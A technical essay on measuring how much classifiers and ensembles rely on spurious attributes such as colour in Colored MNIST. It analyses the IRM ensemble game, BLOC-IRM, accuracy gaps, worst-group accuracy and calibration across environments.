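The halving is also a limiting case. Christidis and colleagues derive the probability of picking the wrong variable. Their formula gives only 11% for 30 training examples, a training correlation of 0.9 and noise as large as the signal (σ = β). If we ignore estimation error in the coefficients, averaging beats picking one variable only when that probability is above 25%, so picking would be better on average here, although its result would vary more.

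Their simulation does not settle whether averaging reduces error by diluting a spurious variable. It used eight variables, six of which affected the target, and made neighbouring variables much more strongly correlated in training than in testing. With a training correlation of 0.9, the best single model had an error of 1.94 and the best averaged pair had 1.26, where unavoidable noise accounts for 1. Neither used the two irrelevant variables, so the gain did not come from diluting a spurious one. The pair included an additional relevant variable, and its predictions varied less from one training sample to another. Each member had a variance of 0.321 and their covariance was 0.047, so the average had a variance of (0.321 + 0.047)/2 = 0.184, compared with 0.729 for the single model. Better evidence for dilution is that the median error over all possible single models rose steeply with the training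 correlation, while the median over all possible pairs stayed fairly stable.

The value of 0.71 also depends on the environment, because the correlation between shape and colour does. Broomell and Budescu model judges as taking weighted averages of shared cues, and find that judges agree more when the cues are more correlated. In a Colored MNIST ensemble of two members with outputs of +1 or −1, one using only shape and the other only colour, the correlation between the members equals the correlation between shape and colour. This is 0.4 at a flip rate of 0.1, zero at 0.5 and −0.4 at 0.9. The ensemble's correlation with colour in those environments is 0.84, 0.71 and 0.55. Its recolouring effect is the same in all three, half that of the member that uses colour.

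Halving an effect may not be enough to make a decision acceptable. *Adverse Impact and Predictive Efficiency of Various Predictor Combinations* (Schmitt, Rogers and colleagues, 1997) examines hiring that combines a test on which groups differ greatly with others on which they differ little. Combining the tests made the group difference substantially smaller, but most combinations still failed the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that each group's hiring rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

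### Majority vote

A majority vote counts hard predictions, so the formula for averaged scores does not apply to it. Suppose that 11 members each agree with colour on 60% of images, independently of one another. At least six agree with it on 75% of images, so the majority follows colour more closely than any member does. With 101 such members, the figure is 98%. Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, trace the theory of such two-way votes to Condorcet, Poisson and Bayes. In its best-known application, many independent voters are trying to find the truth, and the majority vote amplifies their small advantage over chance in the same way that it amplifies a small common preference for colour.

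This growth is a real increase in reliance, whereas the higher correlation of an averaged score is not. If colour alone causes the members' preference, recolouring an image from green to red raises each member's probability of voting for class 1 from 40% to 60%, but raises the majority's from 25% to 75%. Recolouring can therefore affect the majority vote more than twice as much as it affects any member's vote.

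A vote can also reduce reliance. The next table shows how a vote changes the aligned-conflicting gap, D, if 11 members have the same accuracy and make independent mistakes within each group of examples.

| Member accuracy, aligned | Member accuracy, conflicting | Member D | Majority accuracy, conflicting | Majority D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
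| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The effect of a majority vote depends on whether the members are usually right on conflicting examples. If they are, the vote corrects many of the mistakes that colour causes. If they are usually wrong, it discards most of the correct answers that single members would have given. Members trained on the same data will not make fully independent mistakes, and the more their mistakes coincide, the closer the majority's D will be to theirs.

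A majority vote can completely hide one member's reliance on colour. If two members use only shape and always agree, a third member that uses only colour never changes the result, so the majority has a D of zero. Averaging the scores would keep one-third of the effect of recolouring on that member's score. If its scores were three times as large as the others', the average would follow colour on every image where shape and colour disagree.

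### What to report for members and for the ensemble

Very different sets of members can give an ensemble the same correlation with colour. A correlation of 0.57 could come from ten weakly agreeing members at 0.3 each, or from ten identical members at 0.57. Reporting the ensemble's spread as well would distinguish these cases. If each member has a spread of 1, the ensemble's spread is 0.53 in the first case and 1 in the second. Multiplying the ensemble's correlation by its spread gives the members' mean covariance with colour, 0.3 and 0.57 respectively.

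Statistics of the averaged score alone cannot show whether the members' dependence on colour cancels out. To check this, a tester needs the sign and size of each member's within-label difference in score between colours, and the spread of each member's scores, all measured on the scale that the ensemble averages. Correlations between members' scores help to explain why the ensemble's correlation with colour is amplified, but they must be measured in the same environment as the correlations with colour.

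For the ensemble, a report should state the combining rule and give D for the final hard predictions. The members' D values alone don't determine this D, because it also depends on how often their mistakes coincide and, if the ensemble averages scores, on how large those scores are. A mean of the members' absolute correlations can't replace the individual values, because it ignores their signs. Members at +0.6 and −0.6 have the same mean absolute correlation as two members at +0.6, but only the correlations with opposite signs can cancel in the ensemble.

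## The training experiment that used the check

Ahuja and colleagues proposed their ensemble game to find invariant predictors without solving the difficult nested optimization problem in Arjovsky and colleagues' full definition. They plotted correlations with colour to explain why the ensemble's training accuracy kept rising and falling. In the plots, the ensemble's correlation with colour is sometimes close to zero while its two members remain correlated with it in opposite directions.

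### How the game works

The ensemble has one member for each training environment, so it has two on Colored MNIST. Each member gives an image one score per class. The ensemble averages these scores across members and converts the averages to probabilities. Because it averages before converting, equal and opposite colour terms in the two members cancel exactly.

Training proceeds in turns. On member 1's turn, the algorithm changes only member 1's weights, to reduce the whole ensemble's loss on data from environment 1. It then does the same for member 2 on environment 2, and the cycle repeats. In game theory this is best-response dynamics, in which each player in turn makes its best move given the others' current moves. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can gain by changing only its own move. In the experiments behind the paper's tables, a turn was a single training step on a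 batch of 256 images, so it took the member only a small way towards its best response.

The game has two versions. In the fixed version, each member is a network with two hidden layers that takes the image directly. In the variable version, a shared network first turns the image into features, and the members receive only those features. The shared network takes its own turn, reducing the sum of the losses in both environments. It could in principle learn to discard colour before it reaches the members.

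### Why the theorem permits members that use colour

The paper's main theorem is that, for any given features, the ensembles found at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors. The theorem assumes that adding or rescaling functions a member can represent always gives another function a member can represent. This is true of linear classifiers and approximately true of large networks.

The proof has two parts. First, suppose the ensemble's average f is the best possible classifier in both environments. If changing member 1 could lower the loss in environment 1, the new average would be a better classifier there than f, which is a contradiction. Now suppose the ensemble is at equilibrium but some classifier g has a lower loss than the ensemble in environment 1. Member 1 could then switch to 2g minus member 2, which would make the average g and lower the loss, so the ensemble was not at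 equilibrium.

Neither half depends on how the members divide f between them. If f ignores colour, the members can both equal f, or they can be f + k × colour and f − k × colour for any k. The average is f in every case, so if one division is an equilibrium, all of them are. The theorem's guarantee therefore covers the ensemble but not its individual members. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* later identified this as a limitation for anyone who wants a single invariant predictor, and proposed a variant that constrains the members to agree.

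### The fixed game has no equilibrium on Colored MNIST

The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. The fixed game on Colored MNIST has none if the members can represent any function of shape and colour. A red digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 0.923 in environment 1 (p = 0.2) and 0.964 in environment 2 (p = 0.1). Member 1's best response moves the ensemble's prediction to 0.923 and member 2's moves it to 0.964, so one of them can always gain by changing its output.

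The paper's appendix contains an argument that the fixed version is enough to recover the causal features, but the argument does not cover this dataset. The argument drops a term that is zero only if the label noise is independent of the members' inputs. The noise is not independent of them in Colored MNIST, because the colour depends on the noisy label.

The two-bit version of the dataset, with one bit for shape and one for colour, shows what exact best responses would do instead. With squared error, the best predictor for environment 1 is 0.35 × shape + 0.49 × colour, and the best for environment 2 is 0.21 × shape + 0.71 × colour. The table shows how the colour weights change, starting from zero.

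| After the turn of | Member 1 | Member 2 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Member 2 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Member 1 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Member 2 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Member 1 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Member 2 | 0.11 | 1.32 | 0.71 |
| Member 1 | −0.33 | 1.32 | 0.49 |

The members drift apart by the same amount in every round and soon have colour weights of opposite sign. The ensemble alternates between two values, and its hard predictions follow colour at both because its colour weight is always larger than its shape weight. So opposite colour weights in the members are not evidence that the ensemble doesn't rely on colour.

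The drift stops if the weights have limits. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists for linear classifiers with bounded weights, but it guarantees that the ensemble is invariant only if no weight is at its limit. Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar (2020), in *Linear Regression Games*, studied a bounded game of this kind and proved guarantees for new environments "despite not achieving perfect invariance". In the two-bit example, a bounded game has an equilibrium with ensemble weights of 0.30 on shape and 0.51 on colour, compared with 0.29 and 0.60 for ERM on the pooled data. The ensemble therefore relies on colour a little less, but its hard predictions still follow colour.

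### What the plots show

The plots in the main text come from the fixed game on Colored Fashion MNIST, where the task is to tell footwear from clothing. Labels and colours are flipped with the same probabilities as in Colored MNIST. For these plots, Ahuja and colleagues gave each member five training steps per turn, which makes the oscillation easier to see. They report the same pattern on their other datasets and with one step per turn.

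Training accuracy rises at first, and then the ensemble alternates between two states. In one, it is about 88% accurate and strongly correlated with colour. In the other, its accuracy is about 75% and its correlation with colour is close to zero. Member 1's own correlation with colour is positive, and member 2's is negative.

The 88% is higher than the 85% that colour alone gives on the pooled training data, so the ensemble had probably memorised some images. The 75% is what shape alone would give.

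If label 1 and red were both coded as +1, using colour in the usual way would make the ensemble's correlation positive. The correlation is negative in the accurate state, so the plots must code either the class or the colour the other way round. *FL Games* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes the same oscillation with the members' signs reversed. In both accounts, the member trained where colour is more reliable uses colour in the usual direction, and the other member uses it in the opposite direction.

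### The push and pull between the members

Ahuja and colleagues explain the cycle by writing each member's score as a shape term plus a colour term with its own weight. For any given image, both members would get the same error signal, the difference between the true label and the ensemble's predicted probability. The members develop differently only because they train on different images.

1. The ensemble follows colour and is about 88% accurate. Its errors are mostly on conflicting examples, where colour suggests the wrong class. Member 1 trains on environment 1, where 20% of the images are conflicting, and these errors push its colour weight further against the usual direction.
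2. The two colour weights now nearly cancel. The ensemble's correlation with colour shrinks, and its accuracy falls to about 75%.
3. Member 2 trains on environment 2, where 90% of the images are aligned. Many of the ensemble's errors there are on images that colour would have classified correctly, and they push member 2's colour weight further in the usual direction.
4. Member 2's colour weight outweighs member 1's again, and the ensemble returns to the accurate state.

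The oscillation is weak at first because aligned images, the majority in both environments, dominate the early updates. These images produce less error as the ensemble learns to classify them correctly by colour, while the conflicting images keep adding to member 1's opposing weight.

This explains the direction of each push but not its size. Colour is right on 80% of the images in environment 1 and shape on only 75%, so member 1's own data do not justify removing colour from the ensemble. With exact best responses, as in the table above, the ensemble would keep following colour after each of member 1's turns. The state with little colour probably arises because a few training steps move member 1's weight past its best response.

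*FL Games* provides some evidence for this. Gupta and colleagues gave each member more training steps per turn, which brings it closer to its best response. When each member made a full pass through its data on every turn, the fixed game on Colored MNIST converged instead of oscillating, but its test accuracy was lower than in the standard set-up.

### What "close to zero" can mean

Neither the preprint nor the conference version by Ahuja and colleagues defines the correlation in these plots. The axes are labelled only as the model's correlation with colour. The text does not specify whether the calculation used scores, probabilities or predicted classes, which images it included, or whether it controlled for the label. Finding the definition would require reading the source code, which IBM has published.

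The missing definition matters because the plots cannot be showing the raw correlation of hard predictions with colour on the pooled training data, which is one natural reading. In the low state, predictions agree with the label on 75% of images, and the label agrees with colour on 85%, so predictions and colour must agree on at least 75 + 85 − 100 = 60% of images. If the two classes and the two colours are equally common, the raw correlation must therefore be at least 0.20. A colour-blind model with the same accuracy would have a correlation of 0.35.

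The paper lists six categories of clothing and three of footwear for Colored Fashion MNIST, so the dataset is slightly unbalanced. This lowers the minimum to about 0.17 for a model that labels a third of the images as footwear.

"Close to zero" may loosely describe a value around 0.2 on a plot that also shows much larger ones. The plots may use scores, to which this minimum does not apply, or they may cover only some of the images. If the correlation is raw and really is near zero, the ensemble is using colour in reverse in the low state. Calculating the correlation within each label would have avoided the ambiguity.

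The paper also plots the difference in the ensemble's accuracy between the two training environments, which can be calculated without colour labels. The environments' flip rates differ by 0.1, so this difference is a tenth of D on images that the ensemble has not memorised.

### Calculating D from the published accuracies

The tables report mean accuracies over ten runs, in the pooled training data (p = 0.15) and in the test environment (p = 0.9). The accuracy-gap identity gives D as the training accuracy minus the test accuracy, divided by 0.75, and also gives the accuracy each method would have at p = 0.5, where colour is uninformative. The last two columns are calculated from the mean accuracies and do not appear in the paper. IRM is the simplified invariance method of Arjovsky and colleagues, as Ahuja and colleagues ran it.

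| Dataset and method | Training | Test | D | Accuracy at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colored MNIST** | | | | |
| ERM | 84.88% | 10.45% | 0.99 | 50% |
| Fixed game | 63.37% | 59.91% | 0.05 | 62% |
| Variable game | 63.97% | 49.06% | 0.20 | 57% |
| IRM | 59.27% | 62.75% | −0.05 | 61% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 71.81% | 71.36% | 0.01 | 72% |
| **Colored Fashion MNIST** | | | | |
| ERM | 83.17% | 22.46% | 0.81 | 55% |
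| Fixed game | 62.31% | 69.25% | −0.09 | 66% |
| Variable game | 68.96% | 70.19% | −0.02 | 70% |
| IRM | 75.01% | 55.25% | 0.26 | 66% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 74.79% | 74.67% | 0.00 | 75% |

Both games rely on colour far less than ERM does. On Colored MNIST, training the members together causes this reduction. ERM networks trained on only one of the two environments have D values of 0.99 and 1.00, so they follow colour in the same direction, and averaging them would not cancel out its effect.

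But the games also classify shape worse than a network can. On Colored MNIST at p = 0.5, the fixed game scores about 10 points below the greyscale network. The variable game's shared network could have discarded colour, but the game still has a D of 0.20 in this setting, and its accuracy on conflicting examples works out to only 47%.

Test accuracy alone gives a misleading ranking on Colored Fashion MNIST. The fixed game is 14 points more accurate than IRM in the test environment, but the two are level at p = 0.5, so the whole difference comes from colour. IRM relies on the usual association between colour and label, which lowers its accuracy when that association reverses in the test environment. The fixed game does better there because it relies slightly on the reversed association.

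The effect is larger on a third dataset, in which the position of a small patch of noise replaces colour. The variable game's accuracy is 47.70% in training and 61.46% in the test environment. D is −0.18, and at p = 0.5 the accuracy would be only 54%. Most of the model's advantage over guessing in the test environment comes from using the patch in reverse, so the test accuracy alone makes it look more successful than it is. On a fourth dataset, of coloured circles and squares, D is below 0.1 for both games and for IRM, but mainly because they learned very little. All three would be between 51% and 53% accurate at p = 0.5, where a greyscale network gets 67%.

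These values of D are averages across runs. IRM's test accuracy on Colored MNIST has a standard deviation of 9.59 points across runs, or about 0.13 in D, so its mean D of −0.05 probably combines runs that use colour in the usual direction with runs that reverse it. The fixed game's runs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 2.69 points, or about 0.04 in D.

The tables don't give the members' accuracies. The plots are the only evidence that the members use colour, and calculating D from them would require knowing how the correlation was computed.

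### The stopping rule

The ensemble oscillates between two states with different accuracies, so the published figures depend on when training stopped. Ahuja and colleagues let training run for about one pass through the data so that the oscillation could settle. They then stopped as soon as training accuracy fell below a threshold, which they chose by looking at the accuracy plot. This rule is meant to stop training when the ensemble relies less on colour. Stopping in the other state would have produced an ensemble that follows colour and fails in the test environment.

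They reply that the oscillation is stable, so the low state keeps returning and the rule doesn't depend on luck. When they continued training the variable game on the circles and squares for many more steps, the cycle persisted. This supports the claim that a user can reach the low state again, but it doesn't show that the ensemble has converged on an invariant predictor. Further turns would leave an equilibrium unchanged, and here they keep changing the ensemble, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the model that the rule selects.

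The rule also requires some prior knowledge of the dataset. Someone who chooses a threshold from the plot has to believe that the less accurate model is the better one. The experimenters knew that colour was spurious in these datasets and that shape alone gives 75% accuracy. A user without that knowledge would keep the more accurate model.

Low training accuracy does not by itself show that a model makes little use of colour. A model with 63% accuracy on the pooled training data could have any D between −0.44 and 0.74. For the fixed game, the test accuracies rule out the high values.

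Selecting for low training accuracy also tends to favour models that use colour in reverse. For a given accuracy at p = 0.5, a D of −0.2 lowers training accuracy by 7 points and raises test accuracy by 8. A rule that stops training once training accuracy drops is therefore more likely to stop it when member 1's push has gone too far, which improves the published test result. This may explain some of the negative values of D, although IRM, which doesn't use this stopping rule, also has a negative D on two of the four datasets.

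A fairer report would give D (or accuracy at several flip rates) throughout the cycle, and the members' colour effects at the stopping point.

### Damping the oscillation with a memory

*FL Games* adapts the method to federated learning, in which several clients, such as hospitals, train a model together without sharing their data. Each client takes the place of an environment and trains one member. Gupta and colleagues regarded the oscillation as a practical obstacle because there is no obvious point at which to stop training a model whose performance changes at every step.

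Their remedy is to have each client store its most recent models, five in the plotted experiments. When a client trains, its member responds to the other clients' current models and to the average of their stored ones. A sudden change in one member then has less influence on the others. In the fixed game on Colored MNIST, the ensemble's accuracy oscillated about once every 50 rounds instead of at every step.

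The memory slows the oscillation but does not remove it, and they did not claim otherwise. They kept the threshold rule for stopping, so the selection problem remains, although the exact stopping step matters less when the state changes slowly.

They concluded from the high test accuracies that none of their methods relies on the spurious attribute, but the accuracy gaps do not support this. All eight versions of the game they ran on Colored MNIST were more accurate in the test environment than in training, with D between −0.03 and −0.21. The version with the highest test accuracy, 68.34%, is a variable game in which all clients update at once. It also has the most negative D, and would be about 60% accurate at p = 0.5. The fixed game with a memory and turn-by-turn updates has a lower test accuracy, 66.83%, but would be about 65% accurate at p = 0.5. It is probably the better model for a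 user who does not know how colour and label will be associated.

### How memorisation breaks the calculation

These calculations all require accuracy on aligned and on conflicting examples to stay the same from training to test data, and memorisation violates that condition. Gupta, Havaei and colleagues (2022) reported a clear case in a workshop version of the paper, where they compared the games with FedBN, a federated method that keeps each client's normalization layers separate. On Colored MNIST, FedBN was 99.75% accurate in training and 47.16% in the test environment.

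The formula gives an impossible D of 0.70, which would otherwise indicate strong reliance on colour. Accuracy on aligned examples equals the training accuracy plus 0.15 × D, so a D that high would make it 110%. The training accuracy is also far above the 85% ceiling for fresh images, so the network must have memorised individual images, including many with flipped labels. It is right on at least 98% of the conflicting training images, so its D on the training set is close to zero. The test accuracy alone does not narrow D down much on new images. If the network is right on at least half of the new aligned images, D could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.59.

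An implied accuracy above 100% can reveal much milder memorisation. For example, the 87.4% and 17.1% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for ERM imply 101% on aligned examples. But memorisation can also inflate D without pushing the implied accuracy over 100%, especially in a model that is otherwise inaccurate. Because memorisation raises training accuracy and therefore D, it cannot explain the negative values for the games. A tester can avoid the problem by holding back some images from each training environment and calculating D from those.

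## Accuracy across many test environments

Two flip rates are enough to calculate D, but papers that use Colored MNIST usually report test accuracy at only one, p = 0.9. In 2023, *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* showed that which method looks best can depend on this choice, and proposed testing each trained model at 19 flip rates.

### How one test environment misleads

The paper compared three methods trained at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2: the ensemble game, the simplified invariance method of Arjovsky and colleagues (IRM), and Fishr, which compares training gradients across environments. At the standard test flip rate of 0.9, the game was the most accurate and IRM the least. Below 0.4, the order was reversed. The game's accuracy varied the most across test flip rates, but a tester who used only the standard environment would have chosen it as the most invariant of the three,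 which the paper calls a false sense of invariance.

Accuracy equals a − pD, so plotting each model's accuracy against the flip rate gives a straight line. The game had the lowest average accuracy of the three, so it can only have come first at a flip rate of 0.9 if its line slopes upwards. Its D was therefore negative, meaning that it used colour in reverse, as it did in several earlier results.

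### The accuracy gap

The 19 test environments have flip rates from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The paper reports the mean of the 19 accuracies and the accuracy gap, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. If accuracy changes linearly with the flip rate p, the mean is the accuracy at p = 0.5 and the gap is 0.9 times the absolute value of D. A rule that uses only colour has a gap of 90 percentage points.

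The table gives results on Colored MNIST, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns are calculated from the others. BLOC-IRM is the paper's own method, a variant of the game in which the members must agree.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Size of D | Lower of a and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.19% | 90.72 | 1.0 | 0% |
| IRM, full batch | 67.13% | 3.43 | 0.04 | 65% |
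| Fishr, full batch | 67.49% | 4.37 | 0.05 | 65% |
| Game, full batch | 65.69% | 8.75 | 0.10 | 61% |
| IRM, small batches | 68.33% | 2.04 | 0.02 | 67% |
| Fishr, small batches | 68.69% | 2.13 | 0.02 | 68% |
| Game, small batches | 67.73% | 1.67 | 0.02 | 67% |
| BLOC-IRM, small batches | 69.47% | 1.04 | 0.01 | 69% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.39% | 0.32 | 0.00 | 73% |

In most earlier work on invariance methods, every training step used the full set of 50,000 images. Using batches of 1,024 images instead reduced the game's gap from 8.75 points to 1.67, so the training procedure mattered more than the choice among these methods. With small batches, all of them rely very little on colour, and their main weakness is classifying shapes less accurately than the greyscale network.

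Two well-separated environments are enough to determine the line, so the other seventeen of the nineteen only add a check on whether the accuracies lie on a line. If the accuracies don't, something other than the mix of aligned and conflicting examples has changed.

The gap also discards information from the 19 measurements, including the sign of D. Because it can't be negative, chance variation inflates it. If every environment had its own 10,000 test images, a colour-blind model with 69% accuracy would have an expected gap of about 1.7 points, as large as several in the table. The greyscale network's gap of 0.32 suggests that the paper's environments shared images or were larger than that. Fitting a line through the 19 accuracies would preserve the sign and, with 10,000 images per environment, estimate D with a standard error of about 0.004.

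### Making the members agree

The paper criticizes the game for needing all its members to make a prediction, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a single final classifier. This matters to anyone who wants to use or inspect one member alone. It matters less when the members are linear classifiers on shared features, because averaging their scores is then the same as averaging their weights, so the ensemble is itself one linear classifier.

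BLOC-IRM repeats three steps:

1. Each member takes one training step on the data from its own environment.
2. The algorithm replaces every member with the average of their weights, which makes them identical.
3. It updates the shared feature extractor to reduce the total loss plus a penalty. The penalty is the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to the common classifier, and it is zero when no small change to that classifier would reduce the loss there.

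The penalty is necessary because averaging the best classifiers for two environments may not produce the best classifier for either. In experiments without it, the gradients stayed large throughout training. Since the members end up identical, they cannot use colour in opposite directions, and testing the combined predictor also tests each member.

BLOC-IRM had a smaller gap than the game on all seven datasets in the paper. On CelebA, where the task was to detect smiles in celebrity photographs and the spurious attribute was hair colour, the gap was 8.79 points for BLOC-IRM and 12.32 for the game. But BLOC-IRM had the smallest gap of all the methods on only four datasets. Its average accuracy was the highest on all seven, though on two its lead over Fishr was smaller than the variation between runs.

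Agreement alone does not explain the improvement. When the experimenters kept the agreeing members but replaced the penalty with those of other methods, the gap on Colored MNIST was between 4.33 and 8.74 points, compared with 1.67 for the full method. Applying the original penalty to a single classifier gave a gap of 1.32 points, so the penalty probably accounts for most of the gain on this dataset. On a dataset that pairs pictures of birds and planes with digits, the gap was 8.83 points with the penalty alone and 4.89 with the full method, so combining the penalty with agreement helped there.

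The paper also reports results for networks trained in the setting where Kamath and colleagues found that IRM relies on colour more than ERM does. The hard predictions in their two-bit analysis would give both methods a gap of zero, but the trained networks had gaps of 13.79 points for ERM, 27.68 for IRM and 11.01 for BLOC-IRM. This is probably because real networks classify some digits with low confidence, and colour then decides the prediction.

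### When the gap is wrong about colour

A colour-blind model can have a gap if the environments differ in other ways. When the experimenters made the classes, digits or colours in Colored MNIST unbalanced, the greyscale network's gap rose from 0.32 to between 2.76 and 2.88 points. The problem is larger with natural environments. PACS, one of the seven datasets, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and some of these are harder to classify than others. Every method had a gap of 14 to 16 points on PACS, and ERM had the smallest.

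A small gap can be just as misleading. A model that guesses at random is 50% accurate in every environment, so its gap is zero. Guessing also hides reliance on colour. A model that follows colour on a tenth of the images and guesses on the rest has a gap of only 9 points. Its average accuracy is 50%, no better than chance, so a report should always give the average accuracy with the gap.

Two spurious attributes can also offset each other. Suppose that colour and the position of a small patch each disagree with the label at the same rate p, independently. A model follows shape on 60% of images, colour on 20%, and the opposite of the patch on the other 20%. Its accuracy is

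0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.65

at every flip rate, so the gap is zero. If the tester holds the patch's flip rate at 0.1 and varies only that of colour, the accuracy becomes 0.67 − 0.2p and the gap is 18 points. Each suspected attribute therefore needs its own flip rate, varied separately from the others.

### Testing the crossed combinations in text

If two attributes always occur together in the training data, the data cannot show which one the model should use. With text, an experimenter can still write the missing combinations and test the model on them. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to answer X for code with Spanish text and Y for English prose, so language and content predicted the answer equally well. When they tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it classified both by language.

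Their measure was the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. The answer that follows language is X on Spanish prose and Y on English code, and its probability goes in the numerator. The average of the two log-odds is positive if the model follows language and negative if it follows content. Unlike accuracy, it also measures how strongly the model prefers one answer.

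The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 attributes and trained on both pairings of each. They then gave every attribute a single number, its feature strength, so that the difference between two strengths predicts the measure for that pair, as chess ratings predict results. In 92.4% of cases, strengths fitted without a given pair correctly predicted which of its two attributes the model would follow. Attributes that are visible throughout a passage, such as its language, were among the strongest. Whether a passage contained a falsehood or harmful advice was among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn a different attribute instead.

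Assigning each attribute a single strength does not explain every result. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to use mood, but it learned to use confidence when the training data paired confidence with sadness instead.

A value near zero on this measure is as ambiguous as a small accuracy gap. When two attributes were about equally strong, roughly 40% of training runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage. If that answer is X, it counts towards language on Spanish prose and against it on English code, so the two cancel in the average. Accuracy on new passages of the two training types would be about 50%, which would reveal the failure.

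Testing only one of the crossed combinations is not enough either. The researchers added one combination to the training data, labelled by the weaker attribute, and tested the model on the other. The model classified it correctly in 69% of pairs, but consistently failed when the two attributes' strengths differed by more than about 12.7, which corresponds to odds of over 300,000 to 1.

These results need replication. Language models wrote most of the passages and checked their labels. AI tools did most of the work, and no human reviewed the code in detail. The researchers thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong, but gave their overall account about an 80% chance of being correct.

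### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any cell defined by label and attribute. Accuracy in an environment is a weighted average of the cell accuracies, so if environments differ only in these weights, none can have a lower accuracy than the worst cell. A model that guesses scores 50% on this measure, and its consistency across environments does not raise that score. In the example with colour and the patch, the model's accuracy is 65% at every flip rate but only 45% on images where colour conflicts with the label and the patch agrees with it.

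The tester must record every relevant attribute to define the groups. If the test set contains few examples of some group, the minimum accuracy across groups is imprecise and tends to be too low. A low minimum does not identify the cause, since a model that ignores colour but does worse on one label also has a low minimum.

### Distance from the best achievable accuracy

Variation in accuracy is not a fault when the attribute or the environment truly informs the label, though all the measures so far treat it as one. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, give the example of hospitals that use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia. The same X-ray can then have a different correct label in each hospital, and no features of the image can make the hospital irrelevant. Slavutsky and Blei compare each model's accuracy with the best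 that any classifier could achieve in the same environment.

In the paper's version of Colored MNIST, the task is to tell even digits from odd ones. Five-eighths of the even digits and three-eighths of the odd ones are red. In the part of the experiment where colour affects the label, red raises the probability of label 1 by r and green lowers it by r. Training uses r = 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and most of the test environments use negative values, which reverse the effect. The table shows what this implies if the probability of label 1, before the effect of colour, is 0.4 for even digits and 0.6 for odd ones.

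| Effect of colour (r) | Best achievable | Digit alone | Colour alone, as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 62.5% | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 47.5% |
| −0.15 | 67.5% | 63.8% | 32.5% |

The model that uses only the digit still has an accuracy gap of 7.5 points. The best achievable accuracy varies by the same amount, so the gap alone would be a poor reason to reject the model. Ignoring colour puts the model 6 points below the best achievable accuracy in the training environment and level with it where colour has no effect.

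No single model can match the best classifier in every row, because the best classifiers for the first and last rows use colour in opposite ways. Slavutsky and Blei prove a general version of this limit. They show that a model's average distance from the true label probabilities in each environment (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the sum of two terms. The first is the model's distance from the label probabilities averaged over environments. The second is the average distance between those averaged probabilities and each environment's own. A model given only the input cannot reduce the second term.

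Slavutsky and Blei propose a model that adds a random constant for each environment to a shared score, estimates how much that constant varies, and averages over its possible values. On their Colored MNIST data, the model came closest to the best achievable accuracy in every test environment, whether or not colour affected the label. These accuracies do not show how much the model uses colour. A constant added to every score cannot represent a colour effect that changes sign, so it is not obvious why the model did well on this data.

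The measure requires the true label probabilities, which are known only for constructed data. It also penalizes a model for ignoring colour when colour helps predict the label. In the standard Colored MNIST test environment, a rule that reverses the training association between colour and label is 90% accurate, and the ideal shape-based rule scores 15 points lower. The measure is therefore unsuitable for a tester who wants the model to ignore colour.

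### Calibration in each environment

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 75% of the images it gives a 75% probability of label 1 should have label 1. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between predicted and observed frequencies across groups of predictions with similar probabilities, weighted by group size. Calibration error within each environment is closely related to invariance, because the same output from an invariant predictor corresponds to the same frequency of label 1 in every environment.

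The ERM predictor for the two-bit version of Colored MNIST shows why calibration should be measured separately in each environment. Its calibration error is zero on the pooled training data but about 0.04 within each of the two training environments, because predictions that are overconfident in one are underconfident in the other. In the test environment, the error is 0.64. A rule that assigns probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 according to shape has zero calibration error in all three environments.

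Checking calibration can also reveal reliance that doesn't show up in hard predictions. In the setting of Kamath and colleagues, the two-bit ERM predictor has no accuracy gap, but it gives a red digit from 5 to 9 a 97% probability of label 1, while the true probability at p = 0.9 is 50%.

Like a small accuracy gap, good calibration does not show that a model is useful. A model that always answers 50% is calibrated in every environment with balanced labels. A model that ignores colour can also fail a calibration test if it is overconfident.

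Slavutsky and Blei report calibration errors for predicting whether molecules are active in four laboratory tests. Each environment is a group of molecules with the same core structure. Their model had the lowest error on all four tests, between 0.035 and 0.129, compared with 0.169 to 0.317 for ERM. They do not break these figures down by environment, so opposite errors in different groups could cancel out.

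### Noisy labels and accuracy elsewhere

The most accurate model in the usual environment is often also the most accurate elsewhere, and if this always held, much of this testing would be unnecessary. But Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that it can fail when models memorise wrong labels. They trained networks of different widths on a version of Colored MNIST until they made no training errors, then tested them on images with correct labels. Networks that were more accurate under the usual association between colour and label were also more accurate when it changed if few training labels were wrong, but less accurate if many were.

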